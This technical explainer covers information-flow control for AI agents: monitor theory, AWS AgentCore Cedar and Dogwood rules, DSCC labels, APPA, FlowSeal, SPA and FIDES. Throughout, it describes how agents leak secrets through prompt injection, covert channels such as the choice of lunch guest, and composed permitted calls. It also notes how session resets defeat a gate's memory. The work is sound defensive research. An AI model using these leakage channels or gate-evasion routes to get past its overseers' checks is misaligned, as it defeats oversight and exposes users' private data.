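Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, rules that some bad thing never happens. "No refund above $500" is one. Noninterference fails the first condition, since whether the invitation to Ben is a leak depends on what the assistant would have done with a different email. No halting monitor can therefore enforce exactly noninterference, allowing every program that satisfies it and stopping every program that doesn't. (The theorem doesn't promise the converse. Some safety properties are also beyond any monitor.)

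Schneider's limit doesn't apply to analysis of a program's code that covers all its possible runs. Murray and colleagues did this for a kernel of 8,830 lines, but nobody has done it for a large language model.

Clarkson and Schneider later called policies of this wider kind *hyperproperties*. A property of single runs is the set of runs it allows, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it allows or forbids whole systems. Clarkson and Schneider believe that information flow is "intrinsically tied to correlations between (not within) executions".

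They also show how to check some hyperproperties. If two runs are always enough to prove a violation, checking the system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies running side by side. Noninterference can take this form for deterministic systems. A violation occurs when the two copies get the same public inputs but different secrets, and the observer sees different outputs.

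A company could try this by running two copies of an assistant, one with Ana's real mailbox and one with a mailbox in which the takeover email has been altered. If only one copy writes to Ben, there may be a leak. This would at least double the cost of running the model, and someone would first have to know which email to alter. Matching behavior would rule out a leak only for that pair of mailboxes.

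Randomness makes the comparison much harder, because two copies can differ by chance. Suppose the assistant picks Ben 55% of the time if the takeover is on and 50% if it is off. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 1,600 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That might be acceptable in a laboratory, but it is hardly practical to do before the assistant sends each lunch invitation.

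### Enforcing a stricter rule

A monitor can prevent information leaks by enforcing a safety property that is stricter than the absence of leaks and implies it. Schneider explains this in a footnote, although people sometimes conclude the opposite from his theorem. seL4 partly relies on such a property, since it stops a partition from changing anything in a partition it isn't allowed to send to, whether or not the change would carry a secret.

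Schneider's standard example of a safety property is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it blocks every send. Clarkson and Schneider write the rule as a condition on a single run, which must contain no steps i < j such that step i reads a file and step j writes to the network.

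The rule for Ana's assistant would be that once it has opened the mailbox, the gate refuses every action that anyone but Ana can observe, including web searches. Before then, the assistant doesn't know the secret, so the secret can't affect what it does. Afterwards, Ben and the search company see nothing the assistant does. They therefore see the same thing whatever the takeover email says, so the gate guarantees noninterference without comparing two runs.

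The argument holds only if the assistant keeps nothing from one task to the next, as Lampson required, and has no other source for the secret. Other people must also be unable to see the refusals or the assistant's use of shared resources.

The gate must also react to the opening of the mailbox, regardless of what is inside. Suppose it refused messages only after finding an email labeled confidential, and that such an email exists only if the takeover is on. If Ben expects a lunch invitation every Friday, he could infer from a missing one that the takeover is on, so the gate's refusal would itself leak the information.

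The strict rule also blocks some harmless work. Ana could still have the assistant tell Ben that the meeting is at three in a task that never opened her mail, but she could not ask it to look up the time in her mail and tell him, even though the time may have nothing to do with the takeover. A gate that refuses every call guarantees noninterference for any agent, and Schneider uses this extreme case to show why stricter is not always better.

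Lampson's masking rule would allow some messages after the mailbox is open, since Ana could specify them beforehand. But another program would have to send them at set times, because the assistant could leak one bit of information by choosing whether to send an approved message. Costa and colleagues accepted a different compromise in FIDES, which restricts only copying and is designed to provide a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*.

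### Connecting secure systems

Safety properties are easy to combine. Schneider notes that if two monitors watch the same program, together they enforce both rules. A company might expect noninterference to combine the same way, so that two agents that each keep a secret would still keep it when working together.

McCullough showed in the late 1980s, in work that includes *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one. Whether it does depends on the definition of security and on how the systems are connected. Connecting systems can break *generalized noninterference*, a version of noninterference for systems that make random choices or other choices their inputs don't determine. It requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of the first and everything the public saw in the second,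 so whatever the public sees is compatible with every possible secret.

Two simple agents show how the failure happens. The first tosses a coin and privately tells the second how it landed. It then waits for a private answer, "heads" or "tails", and invites Ben to lunch if the answer matches the coin and Carla if it doesn't. This agent is secure on its own because, whatever answer it gets, the coin could have landed either way, so both invitations remain possible.

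The second agent reads Ana's mailbox. If the takeover is on, it answers with the side the coin landed on, and otherwise with the opposite side. It is also secure on its own, because it never sends anything to the public. When the two agents are connected, the first invites Ben exactly when the takeover is on, because the coin protects the secret only if the answer doesn't depend on the toss.

The loop is essential here because information goes from the first agent to the second and back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that systems with noninterference keep it when connected without feedback. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) showed that when the parts satisfy generalized noninterference, only a feedback connection can make the whole insecure. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) found that two such systems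 stay secure when output passes only from one to the other.

Some stronger definitions still hold when systems are connected with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called *restrictiveness*, which a combined system has if all its parts have it. The coin-tossing agent doesn't have it, because once the coin has landed, a private answer determines what the public sees. McLean points out that *noninference* also holds under feedback but is too weak in general, since it lets added secret inputs influence public outputs.

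The problem also affects definitions in practical use. Tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce progress-insensitive noninterference, which disregards what an observer learns from whether a program keeps making progress. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs that each satisfy this condition can form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

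The seL4 proof avoids this difficulty because it covers all the partitions together and assumes they collude. AI agents normally work with feedback, since they read the result of every tool call. So if Ana's company has tested her mail assistant and a scheduling agent separately, it has to test them again as one system before letting them exchange messages.

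## Amazon's AgentCore Policy, a gate that judges one call at a time

Schneider's monitor can base its decision on everything a program has done so far, but many commercial gates evaluate each call by itself. One well-documented example is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for running AI agents. AWS announced its general release in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Its standard rules use only information from the current request, although customers can now also write rules that take earlier calls into account.

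### The gateway

AgentCore runs the agent in an isolated environment called the Runtime, whose network controls let it send data only to a gateway. Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, describes this gateway as the only hole in the box. A company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to the gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks each request against the rules before the agent can reach the tool.

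The rules cover only traffic that passes through the gateway, and once they allow a tool to run, they have no control over what it does. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description promises, but also reports the size of the contents to an outside server.

### A rule for the assistant

Customers write the standard rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access control. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, each rule has an effect (*permit* or *forbid*), a scope and usually a condition. The scope specifies who is asking, which tool they want and which gateway the request goes through. The condition can refer to the call's arguments, the current time and facts in the user's login token, such as a username, but not to earlier calls.

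The gateway allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and an engine with no rules refuses every call. A single forbid rule with no conditions shuts off every tool, which AWS's *Common policy patterns* suggests for emergencies.

Suppose the company directory contains only Ben, Carla and Dev. This rule lets Ana's assistant send messages to them:

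```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"OfficeTools___send_message",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "ana" &&
  ["ben", "carla", "dev"].contains(context.input.recipient)
};
```

The first two conditions check that the request comes from Ana's account, and the third checks the recipient. If this is the only rule about messages, the gateway makes these decisions:

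| Requested message | Recipient | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lunch at one?" | Ben | The permit rule | Allow |
| "Lunch at one?" | Eve, who works elsewhere | None | Refuse |
| The full text of the takeover email | Ben | The permit rule | Allow |

For the first message, all three conditions are true, so the gateway passes the call to the tool. For the second, the recipient condition is false and no other rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it and the tool never runs. The gateway allows the third message because the rule has no condition on its text.

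The company could add a rule about the text, since AWS's *Policy authoring guide* also describes conditions that use a content filter's result, such as a score for how likely the text is to be an attack. A filter might catch the pasted email but not a coded lunch invitation.

### The designers' case

Brooker mainly argues that the model cannot use persuasion to get past such a rule. A malicious email might convince the assistant that Eve is a colleague, but it can't add her to the list.

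AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also recommends a gateway over checks inside each tool, which are hard to audit when a company has many tools. The gateway hides from the model any tool that the rules would always refuse.

However, the model still writes the arguments of each tool call. It can't change the username in Ana's token, but one of AWS's examples, a rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old, takes the order date from the tool call. If the model mistakenly supplies a recent date for an old order, the rule won't block the refund.

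The designers also argue that companies can analyze the rules before using them. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so software can translate a set of rules into a mathematical formula and check every possible request at once. AWS gives the example of a permit rule for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have both tiers, so the analysis reports that the rule never allows anything.

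The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In another AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, cites this kind of comparison as one reason NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its agent sandbox.

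For Ana's company, such an analysis could prove that the rules never let the assistant message anyone except Ben, Carla and Dev. Testing could not prove this, because there are too many possible messages to try. But the proof covers only single calls. Cedar can't describe a sequence of calls, so the analysis can't determine whether several permitted messages together reveal the takeover.

It also can't predict how much useful work a rule will block. To measure this, AWS provides a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. *NOMOS* reports a similar test, which replayed recorded airline conversations against its rules. One rule, which may look sensible on paper, required the customer's confirmation before a booking. The replay showed that it would have refused five of the six booking calls in conversations that ended successfully.

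### What the airline study measured

Reddy and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that checking single calls is worthwhile. In their tests on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. These gates don't use Cedar, and they can read the airline's database, so they can check a reservation's real date instead of relying on the one in the call.

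When the researchers repeated the experiment with three times as many trials, the gates again raised the agent's success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. It completed 8% of the tasks in all five attempts without gates and 26% with them.

The gates varied widely in quality. The researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. By this measure, all 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate were wrong. A deterministic gate with a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. Even a correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. In one task, the agent kept making calls that a gate refused, and it failed all five attempts.

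Gates are also less useful where the tools already enforce the policy. In a test on eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study measures mistakes, and no adversary was trying to get around the gates. The closest case was a simulated customer who gave false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The cancellation gate handled this well because it relied on the database instead of the customer's story. But the benchmark judged each attempt by the final state of the database, so an agent that leaked a customer's details while leaving the records correct could still have passed. A gate can recognize a forbidden cancellation from one call and the current database, but those aren't enough to recognize a leak spread over several permitted calls.

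### A file copy and a Git command

The example from Adam and colleagues at Brown University needs only two such calls. A programmer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the new project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The agent copies the file with one tool and uploads the project with another that runs Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. If the file contains a private key for an online service, the upload exposes the key.

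The programmer asked for both actions, and each can be harmless on its own. The leak also doesn't require an attacker or a model with bad intentions. Adam and colleagues observed it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, even though they had made the agent aware of what the file contained.

When the agent requests the upload, a gate that checks only the current call can't detect that the project now contains a secret key. In a harmless version of the test, the file contained only a setting for error reports. The Git command could be identical in both versions, so a gate that checks only the command must allow both uploads or refuse both. A list of approved destinations wouldn't help, because the programmer wants the code to go to GitHub.

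This is why Adam and colleagues think fixed rules for all situations can't solve the problem. A rule that allows Git to use the network doesn't prevent the leak. Cutting off the network does, but it also makes publishing impossible, and they expect users to turn off such a restriction quickly.

They tested this with a sandbox from Anthropic that applied one fixed policy to the whole tool server. The policy was too loose for one task, where it let the agent upload the project whether or not it contained the key. It was too strict for another, where it blocked a change to a settings file that the user had explicitly requested.

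Their own prototype applies a new policy to each tool call. Before the upload, it can hide the configuration file from Git, so the rest of the project still gets published. In all three scenarios they tried, it allowed the harmless version and stopped the harmful one.

This result is promising but preliminary. The researchers replayed recorded sessions, and tool developers would have to build the necessary controls into their code. More importantly, the prototype relies on something else to supply the right policy before each call, including whether the file is sensitive. The test shows that a system can act on this missing information once it has it, but doesn't address how to find it automatically.

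### Rules that use session history

AWS acknowledges the limits of judging calls separately. Its *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Each call can pass a check that considers it alone.

Since August 2026, AgentCore has also accepted rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a transfer only if a lookup in the same session returned that account within the past hour. Ana's company could likewise apply Schneider's rule against sending after reading by forbidding messages once the assistant has asked to open the mailbox.

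Dogwood distinguishes between a request and the tool's response, which AgentCore records shortly after the call finishes, and a rule's effect can depend on which one it uses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example in which an agent makes three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. For the same reason, Ana's company should block messages as soon as the assistant requests the mailbox. If the rule waited for the response, the assistant might be able to send a message immediately after reading the mailbox.

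The gate's memory can also differ from the agent's. A rule can cover at most the past 24 hours of one session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that a new session starts a new count, and the authoring guide for these rules warns that a per-session limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If Ana's software started a new session but kept the old conversation, the takeover email would still be in the model's context, but the gate would have no record that the model had read anything.

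Customers also give up Cedar's automated analysis, one of its main advantages. InfoQ reports that the analysis doesn't work on rules that use history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The company would have to deploy the rule that forbids sending after reading without first checking it this way.

A record of earlier calls helps only partly in the Git example. A rule that forbids uploading after any file copy would protect the key, but it would also block the harmless project. AgentCore records the inputs and outputs that each tool declares, so if the copying tool reports only a file name and whether it succeeded, the history looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the gate also needs information about how sensitive the copied data is.

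## Gates that remember what the agent has read: a study of 32 tools

To stop the Git leak, the gate needed to know that the copied file contained a secret. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, propose supplying that information with labels. Their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), gives every tool and every record a sensitivity level. It also keeps a level for the whole session, which can rise but never fall. (The lead author is Chris Schneider of Microsoft, not Fred Schneider, who proved the theorem about monitors.)

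Some evidence suggests that this kind of memory matters. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a gate for groups of agents that carries labels from protected sources to later actions. When its designers stopped the gate from carrying labels, attacks succeeded more often, even though the gate still received the same events. On every benchmark, this change did more damage than removing any other part.

### Two checks

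DSCC makes its first check before the session starts, when the agent requests the tools it will need. Each tool has a policy that assigns it one of four levels (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) and specifies whether the tool sends data out of the company and whether its data may leave at all. The policy also lists the networks on which the tool may run and sets a maximum session length.

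DSCC combines tools by taking the strictest value of each item. The session gets the highest level of any tool, the shortest time limit, and only the networks that all the tools allow. If any tool's data may not leave, no data may leave. Adding a tool can therefore never loosen the restrictions.

DSCC has to check the whole set of tools, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run on networks A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Every pair shares a network, but the three tools have none in common.

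DSCC blocks any combination that includes an outbound tool if any tool's data is not allowed to leave or if the session's level is Confidential or higher. Its default setting, *clearance mode*, also blocks combinations of tools with different levels. The alternative, *taint mode*, allows these combinations, so a planning tool rated Internal may handle Confidential data as long as the result stays Confidential.

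The second check runs during the session, because a tool's level doesn't determine what the agent will actually read. A file reader cleared for Confidential data might open only public files. Each time the agent opens a record, DSCC updates two values:

C ← max(C, C_record)

φ ← max(φ, φ_record)

Here C is the session's level, and φ is 1 if the session contains data that may not leave the company and 0 otherwise. If the agent requests an outbound tool while φ is 1, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session.

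### One session, step by step

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent analyzes company data and tries to upload the result to a cloud service.

| Step | Request | Level afterwards | φ afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read public documents | Public | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | Look up product prices | Public | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Look up employee salaries | Confidential | 1 | Allow |
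| 4 | Upload a file to the cloud | Confidential | 1 | Block and end the session |

The salary query succeeds because the database tool may handle Confidential data, but the query raises C to Confidential and sets φ to 1. Neither value can go back down, so DSCC blocks the upload. DSCC would block it even if the file contained only product prices, because it doesn't track which data went into the file.

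Under DSCC's own rules, however, the first check would have refused this session in either mode, because the database tool is Confidential and the upload tool is outbound. It would also have refused the researchers' example of a harmless session, in which an agent reads public documents and posts a summary to Slack, a messaging service. With the published set of tools, the second check matters only when a record is more sensitive than its tool's policy indicates. For instance, a web tool rated Public might return a record that is not allowed to leave the company.

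When the second check blocks an action, the block itself can leak information. For example, Ben could learn something from not receiving a lunch invitation. The first check avoids this because it decides before the agent has read anything.

### What the block rates measure

Schneider and colleagues tested the first check on 32 tools. Ten were common company tools, such as a database query and a messaging service, and 22 were modeled on those of a coding agent. Each tool followed one of 16 policies, and the researchers ran every pair and triple through the check.

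| Combination | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

No agent took part in this test, and you can work out the results for policies by counting labels. Six policies are Confidential, five Internal, three Public and two Restricted. Clearance mode allows only pairs at the same level, of which there are 15 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 29. A separate boundary rule blocks the four that combine the email tool, which is Internal but outbound, with another Internal tool, leaving 25 permitted pairs out of 120.

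Taint mode amounts to an even simpler rule, that a session can use the company's internal tools or send something out, but not both. Any two of the twelve policies that keep data inside the company can be combined, which gives 66 pairs, and so can any two of the three public outbound policies, which gives three more. No policy from one group can be combined with one from the other, and email can't be combined with anything. The rule is stricter than Fred Schneider's rule against sending after reading, because it also rules out sending first and reading later.

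A blocked combination therefore shows that the labels conflict, not that an agent would have leaked anything. For example, clearance mode blocks an agent from using the company wiki and the database together, although neither tool can send data out. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on how a company distributes its policies among the levels, and that DSCC can't distinguish necessary blocks from overly broad ones. If a company put every tool at the same level, the clearance check would never block anything, but the company would be no safer.

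Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is still better than blocking too little, because people notice an unnecessary block and can correct the policy, but nobody can undo a leak. That seems reasonable for any one block, but a company whose assistant can't both read mail and send it will probably loosen the labels until it can. The researchers also expect tool developers to prefer permissive policies, and therefore want a central security team to set minimum levels.

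An allowed combination isn't necessarily safe either. If Ana's company classifies its internal messaging tool as keeping data inside, DSCC will let her assistant paste the takeover email into a message to Ben, because the four levels only separate the company from outsiders.

The labels may also be wrong. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) points out that guarantees of this type hold only for each written policy element, so overall safety can depend on many separate decisions all being right. If each of 16 policies had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 44%.

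More detailed labels can help. When *SafeFlow* increased the number of labels from 4 to 14, the share of successful attacks fell from 22.1% to 8.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.4%. But someone has to write and maintain the additional labels and rules.

### Label creep

After the salary query, the agent in the example can't upload anything, however harmless, for the rest of the session. This is a case of *label creep*, in which sensitive labels spread until they restrict work that has little to do with the original secret. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread through a group of agents and whether a better layout of the group can prevent label creep.

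In the simulation, several agents share a task of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Some calls introduce data labelled sensitive. An agent that receives this data takes on the label and cannot lose it before the task ends. Agents with no direct link pass results through other agents, which take on the label too. At Ana's company, a mail agent might send a meeting time to a calendar agent through a coordinator. The coordinator would then be labelled sensitive, and so would every agent to which it later passed information.

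The simulation didn't use a language model. A program generated 1,000 random tasks and simulated 10 million runs on each of ten network layouts with five working agents. The researchers estimated the loss of utility as

L = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls,

where a sensitive call is one that introduces the label or runs under it. If 12 of the 20 calls are sensitive, L is 60%. This is only a rough stand-in for lost work, because a real gate would let many of those calls through. Reading a second confidential file, for example, does no harm by itself.

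Denser networks almost always lost less utility. A network's density is the number of its links divided by the number possible, so five agents in a ring, with 5 of 10 possible links, have a density of 0.5. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96. The researchers left out the tenth layout because it changes with each task. Direct links help because fewer agents in between pick up the label.

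However, a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are, and nine layouts is a small sample. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced a sensitive label, a ring lost about 3 percentage points more than the ideal layout, and a star, in which everything passes through one hub, lost about 5 points more.

Denser networks also take more work to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did concentrating the sensitive tools in a few of them. But labels spread even in the ideal layout, which links two agents directly whenever one needs the other's results and has no other links. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't prevent the loss and that these systems also need *declassification*, a deliberate, controlled loosening of a label.

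### Approved ways around a block

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can't get past a block on a recipient by reading more. The APPA system combines labels by the same rule as Costa and colleagues' agent, so reading can only remove people from the list of permitted readers.

After a refusal, APPA therefore lists the ways forward that the company's policy allows. A manager might approve that one call, but the label stays the same, so the next call needs its own approval. A trusted program might remove the confidential parts of a document. If a rule requires an earlier step, such as logging a contract before sending it, the agent can complete that step and try again.

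The agent can also avoid picking up the label by having a copy of itself do the reading. The copy starts with the same history and label, and the system deletes it afterwards. It can return an answer only in a form fixed beforehand, such as a choice from a list. Ana's assistant could use a copy to find a meeting time in her mail. If there are 16 possible times, the answer carries at most 4 bits, but one bit is enough to reveal whether the takeover is on. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list still lets a little information through. Someone at the company has to decide whether the answer may go to people who aren't allowed to read the mail.

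APPA checks both the current label and the label that a call would produce. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A gate that checked only the current label would allow the email, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

The researchers tested APPA on 20 simulated corporate workflows. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded in 88% of runs. Its success rate fell to 56.5% without temporary copies and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. With the protections off, the agent succeeded in 90.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 33%.

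In these workflows, recovery restored most of the task success lost to blocking. But the team designed the workflows to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of security tests, APPA's success rate across three models was 64–77%, compared with 83–98% for unprotected agents.

APPA guarantees that every release that needs an exception gets one under the company's rules. This guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and on whoever approves the exceptions. Kravchenko and colleagues say that it is not general noninterference, and they exclude covert channels used by a malicious model.

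### A second model as the judge

Because people can't review every message, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) leaves much of the decision to a second language model. In the paper's system, FlowSeal, ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write to someone outside. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't already listed as trusted or blocked, the second model receives those records and the proposed text. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. The second model never receives the conversation, so an outsider who has misled the agent can't address the second model directly.

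FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem states that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the second model wrongly answers SAFE. That exception is large, and Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about gates avoided it by excluding language models from the authorization function.

But the judgment was usually right in the tests. In one attack, an outsider presented a request for private information as ordinary teamwork. With FlowSeal, 0.5% of sensitive items leaked, compared with 52.2% under an earlier defense, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

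The researchers also replaced the second model with fixed answers. When FlowSeal approved everything that would have gone to the model, 24.9% of the items leaked. When it blocked all of it, only 1.3% leaked, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Even with the second model, the agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items when the owner of the data was willing to consent, compared with 61–86% under four other defenses.

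Shim and colleagues point out that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. The lunch invitations would be even harder to catch, because the second model's input doesn't include who will receive them. FlowSeal assumes the agent itself is trustworthy, so it isn't meant to stop an agent that leaks on purpose.

### Agents that keep notes

DSCC starts each session at Public unless someone supplies a higher level. If Ana's assistant saved notes from her mail on Monday, it could start Tuesday's session with the notes but without their label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses this by storing every result with its label and restoring the label when a later request uses the result.

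SPA also requires the model to write a complete plan before any tool runs. The model works from the user's request and descriptions of the stored results, without access to their contents. A separate program then checks where the plan would send data and either rejects the plan or carries it out unchanged.

This lets SPA catch some implicit flows without blocking every later message. Suppose the plan is to invite Ben if the takeover is on and Carla if it is off. SPA gives both invitations the label of the takeover email, because the email determines which one goes out. It then rejects the plan if the messaging tool isn't allowed to receive data with that label. But if the plan is to read the email and invite Ben either way, the invitation doesn't depend on the email, so it doesn't need the label. DSCC can't make this distinction because it keeps a single level for the session.

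In tests with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, turning on the label checks reduced the success rate from 62.5% to 35.3% on 97 tasks that the researchers had divided into several requests. Most of this drop probably came from SPA's checks on whether data is trustworthy rather than its secrecy checks. SPA mainly rejected plans that used untrusted data in important actions, such as sending a payment to an account number taken from an emailed invoice.

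Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the label checks and 0.2% with them, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much protection the checks add. Girrens and Wang call their attack a weak test of instructions that lie dormant until a later request. SPA's guarantee also depends on the company's labels for each tool and doesn't cover side channels below the trusted software.

### Permitted totals that reveal a secret

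A sensitivity level records the most sensitive thing the agent has read, but not how much information the agent has already sent out. Researchers studied this problem in the 1970s, in databases that published totals and averages but kept each person's record private. *Data Security*, a 1979 survey by Denning and Denning, treats it separately from controlling flows, because people can combine the answers to permitted questions to work out private information.

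Suppose a company database contains three bonuses: $4,000 for Ben, $7,000 for Carla and $5,000 for Dev. A gate allows any total that covers at least two people. Someone asks for two totals:

Ben + Carla + Dev = $16,000

Ben + Dev = $9,000

Subtracting the second from the first gives Carla's bonus, $7,000. Refusing to give the total for all three wouldn't help, since the pair totals are $11,000 (Ben and Carla), $12,000 (Carla and Dev) and $9,000 (Ben and Dev), and (11,000 + 12,000 − 9,000) / 2 is again 7,000. *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that refusing to answer questions about small groups almost never protects individual records.

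A session level doesn't help either, because no rating lets the gate release either total alone but block the two together. If the company rates the totals Public, the session level stays Public however many the agent reads, since max(Public, Public) = Public. If the company rates them Confidential, the gate blocks even one.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, had already noticed this weakness in systems that track where data came from, which they said "have no notion of a history of information already given out". They proved that limits on the questions can work. If every total covers exactly k people and any two totals have at most r people in common, a person who knows none of the values beforehand needs at least

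1 + (k − 1) / r

totals to find one of them. With groups of 10 that overlap by at most one person, that is 10 totals, so a gate could safely answer nine. If groups may overlap by nine people, the formula guarantees only that one total is not enough. The limit also gets weaker if the person already knows some of the values, which a gate has no way to check.

### A budget for leakage

*Differential privacy* instead adds random noise to each answer and keeps a running total of the possible leakage. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which has published guidelines for evaluating claims about it. A method M satisfies the definition with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of answers S,

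Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including Carla's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 1.11 times if ε is 0.1. The values of ε add up over a series of answers, so two answers at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 0.2, which raises the limit to about 1.22 times. A company can, for example, set a total budget of 1 and stop after ten such answers.

The noise needed for this can make answers about small groups useless. If no bonus exceeds $10,000, the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds noise on the scale of 10,000 / 0.1 = $100,000. That would hide the total for Ben, Carla and Dev. For 10,000 employees with an average bonus of $5,000, the same noise would be only 0.2% of the total.

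In principle, a company could apply the same budget to the takeover. Suppose Ben and Carla both see who gets each lunch invitation and initially think the takeover is as likely to be on as off. With ε = 0.1 for each invitation, they could correctly guess whether it is on at most 52.5% of the time after one invitation, and at most 73.1% after ten.

But somebody would have to ensure that each invitation stays within its limit, and nobody knows how to calculate ε for a language model's choice of lunch guest. A program outside the model could guarantee the limit by adding randomness. If the only possible guests were Ben and Carla, the program would have to ignore the assistant's choice and toss a coin about 95% of the time.

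## FIDES, Microsoft's agent that tracks labels

DSCC keeps a single sensitivity level for a whole session, so one confidential record can block every later message. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels each piece of data separately and lets the agent pass data along without reading it, which avoids much of the label creep. It still restricts only copying. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because they thought a stronger guarantee would leave the agent with little to do.

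### Two labels on every piece of data

In FIDES, a confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). An email from a stranger is untrusted because it may contain a prompt injection. The board's email to Ana about the takeover is trusted and only Ana may read it, so its label is the pair (T, {Ana}).

When data comes from two sources, FIDES keeps only their shared readers and the lower level of trust. This operation, called a *join* and written ⊔, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both originals.

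Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written to him. If we treat Marco's email as untrusted, a reply that draws on both emails gets the label

(T, {Alex, Priya}) ⊔ (U, {Alex, Marco}) = (U, {Alex}).

Marco isn't on the resulting list, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the list would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. FIDES doesn't check whether the reply mentions sales figures, so it also holds back a harmless answer.

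### The check before each call

The part of FIDES that decides what to do after each message is the *planner*. FIDES adds three steps to the usual agent loop:

1. When the planner queries the model, the model's response gets the join of the labels on everything the model received. FIDES can't tell which parts influenced the response, so it assumes that all of them did.
2. If the response requests a tool call, FIDES checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy. The tool runs only if they pass.
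3. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool may read.

FIDES has two basic policies. Under the *trusted action* policy, a call with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data. Under the *permitted readers* policy, a call may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

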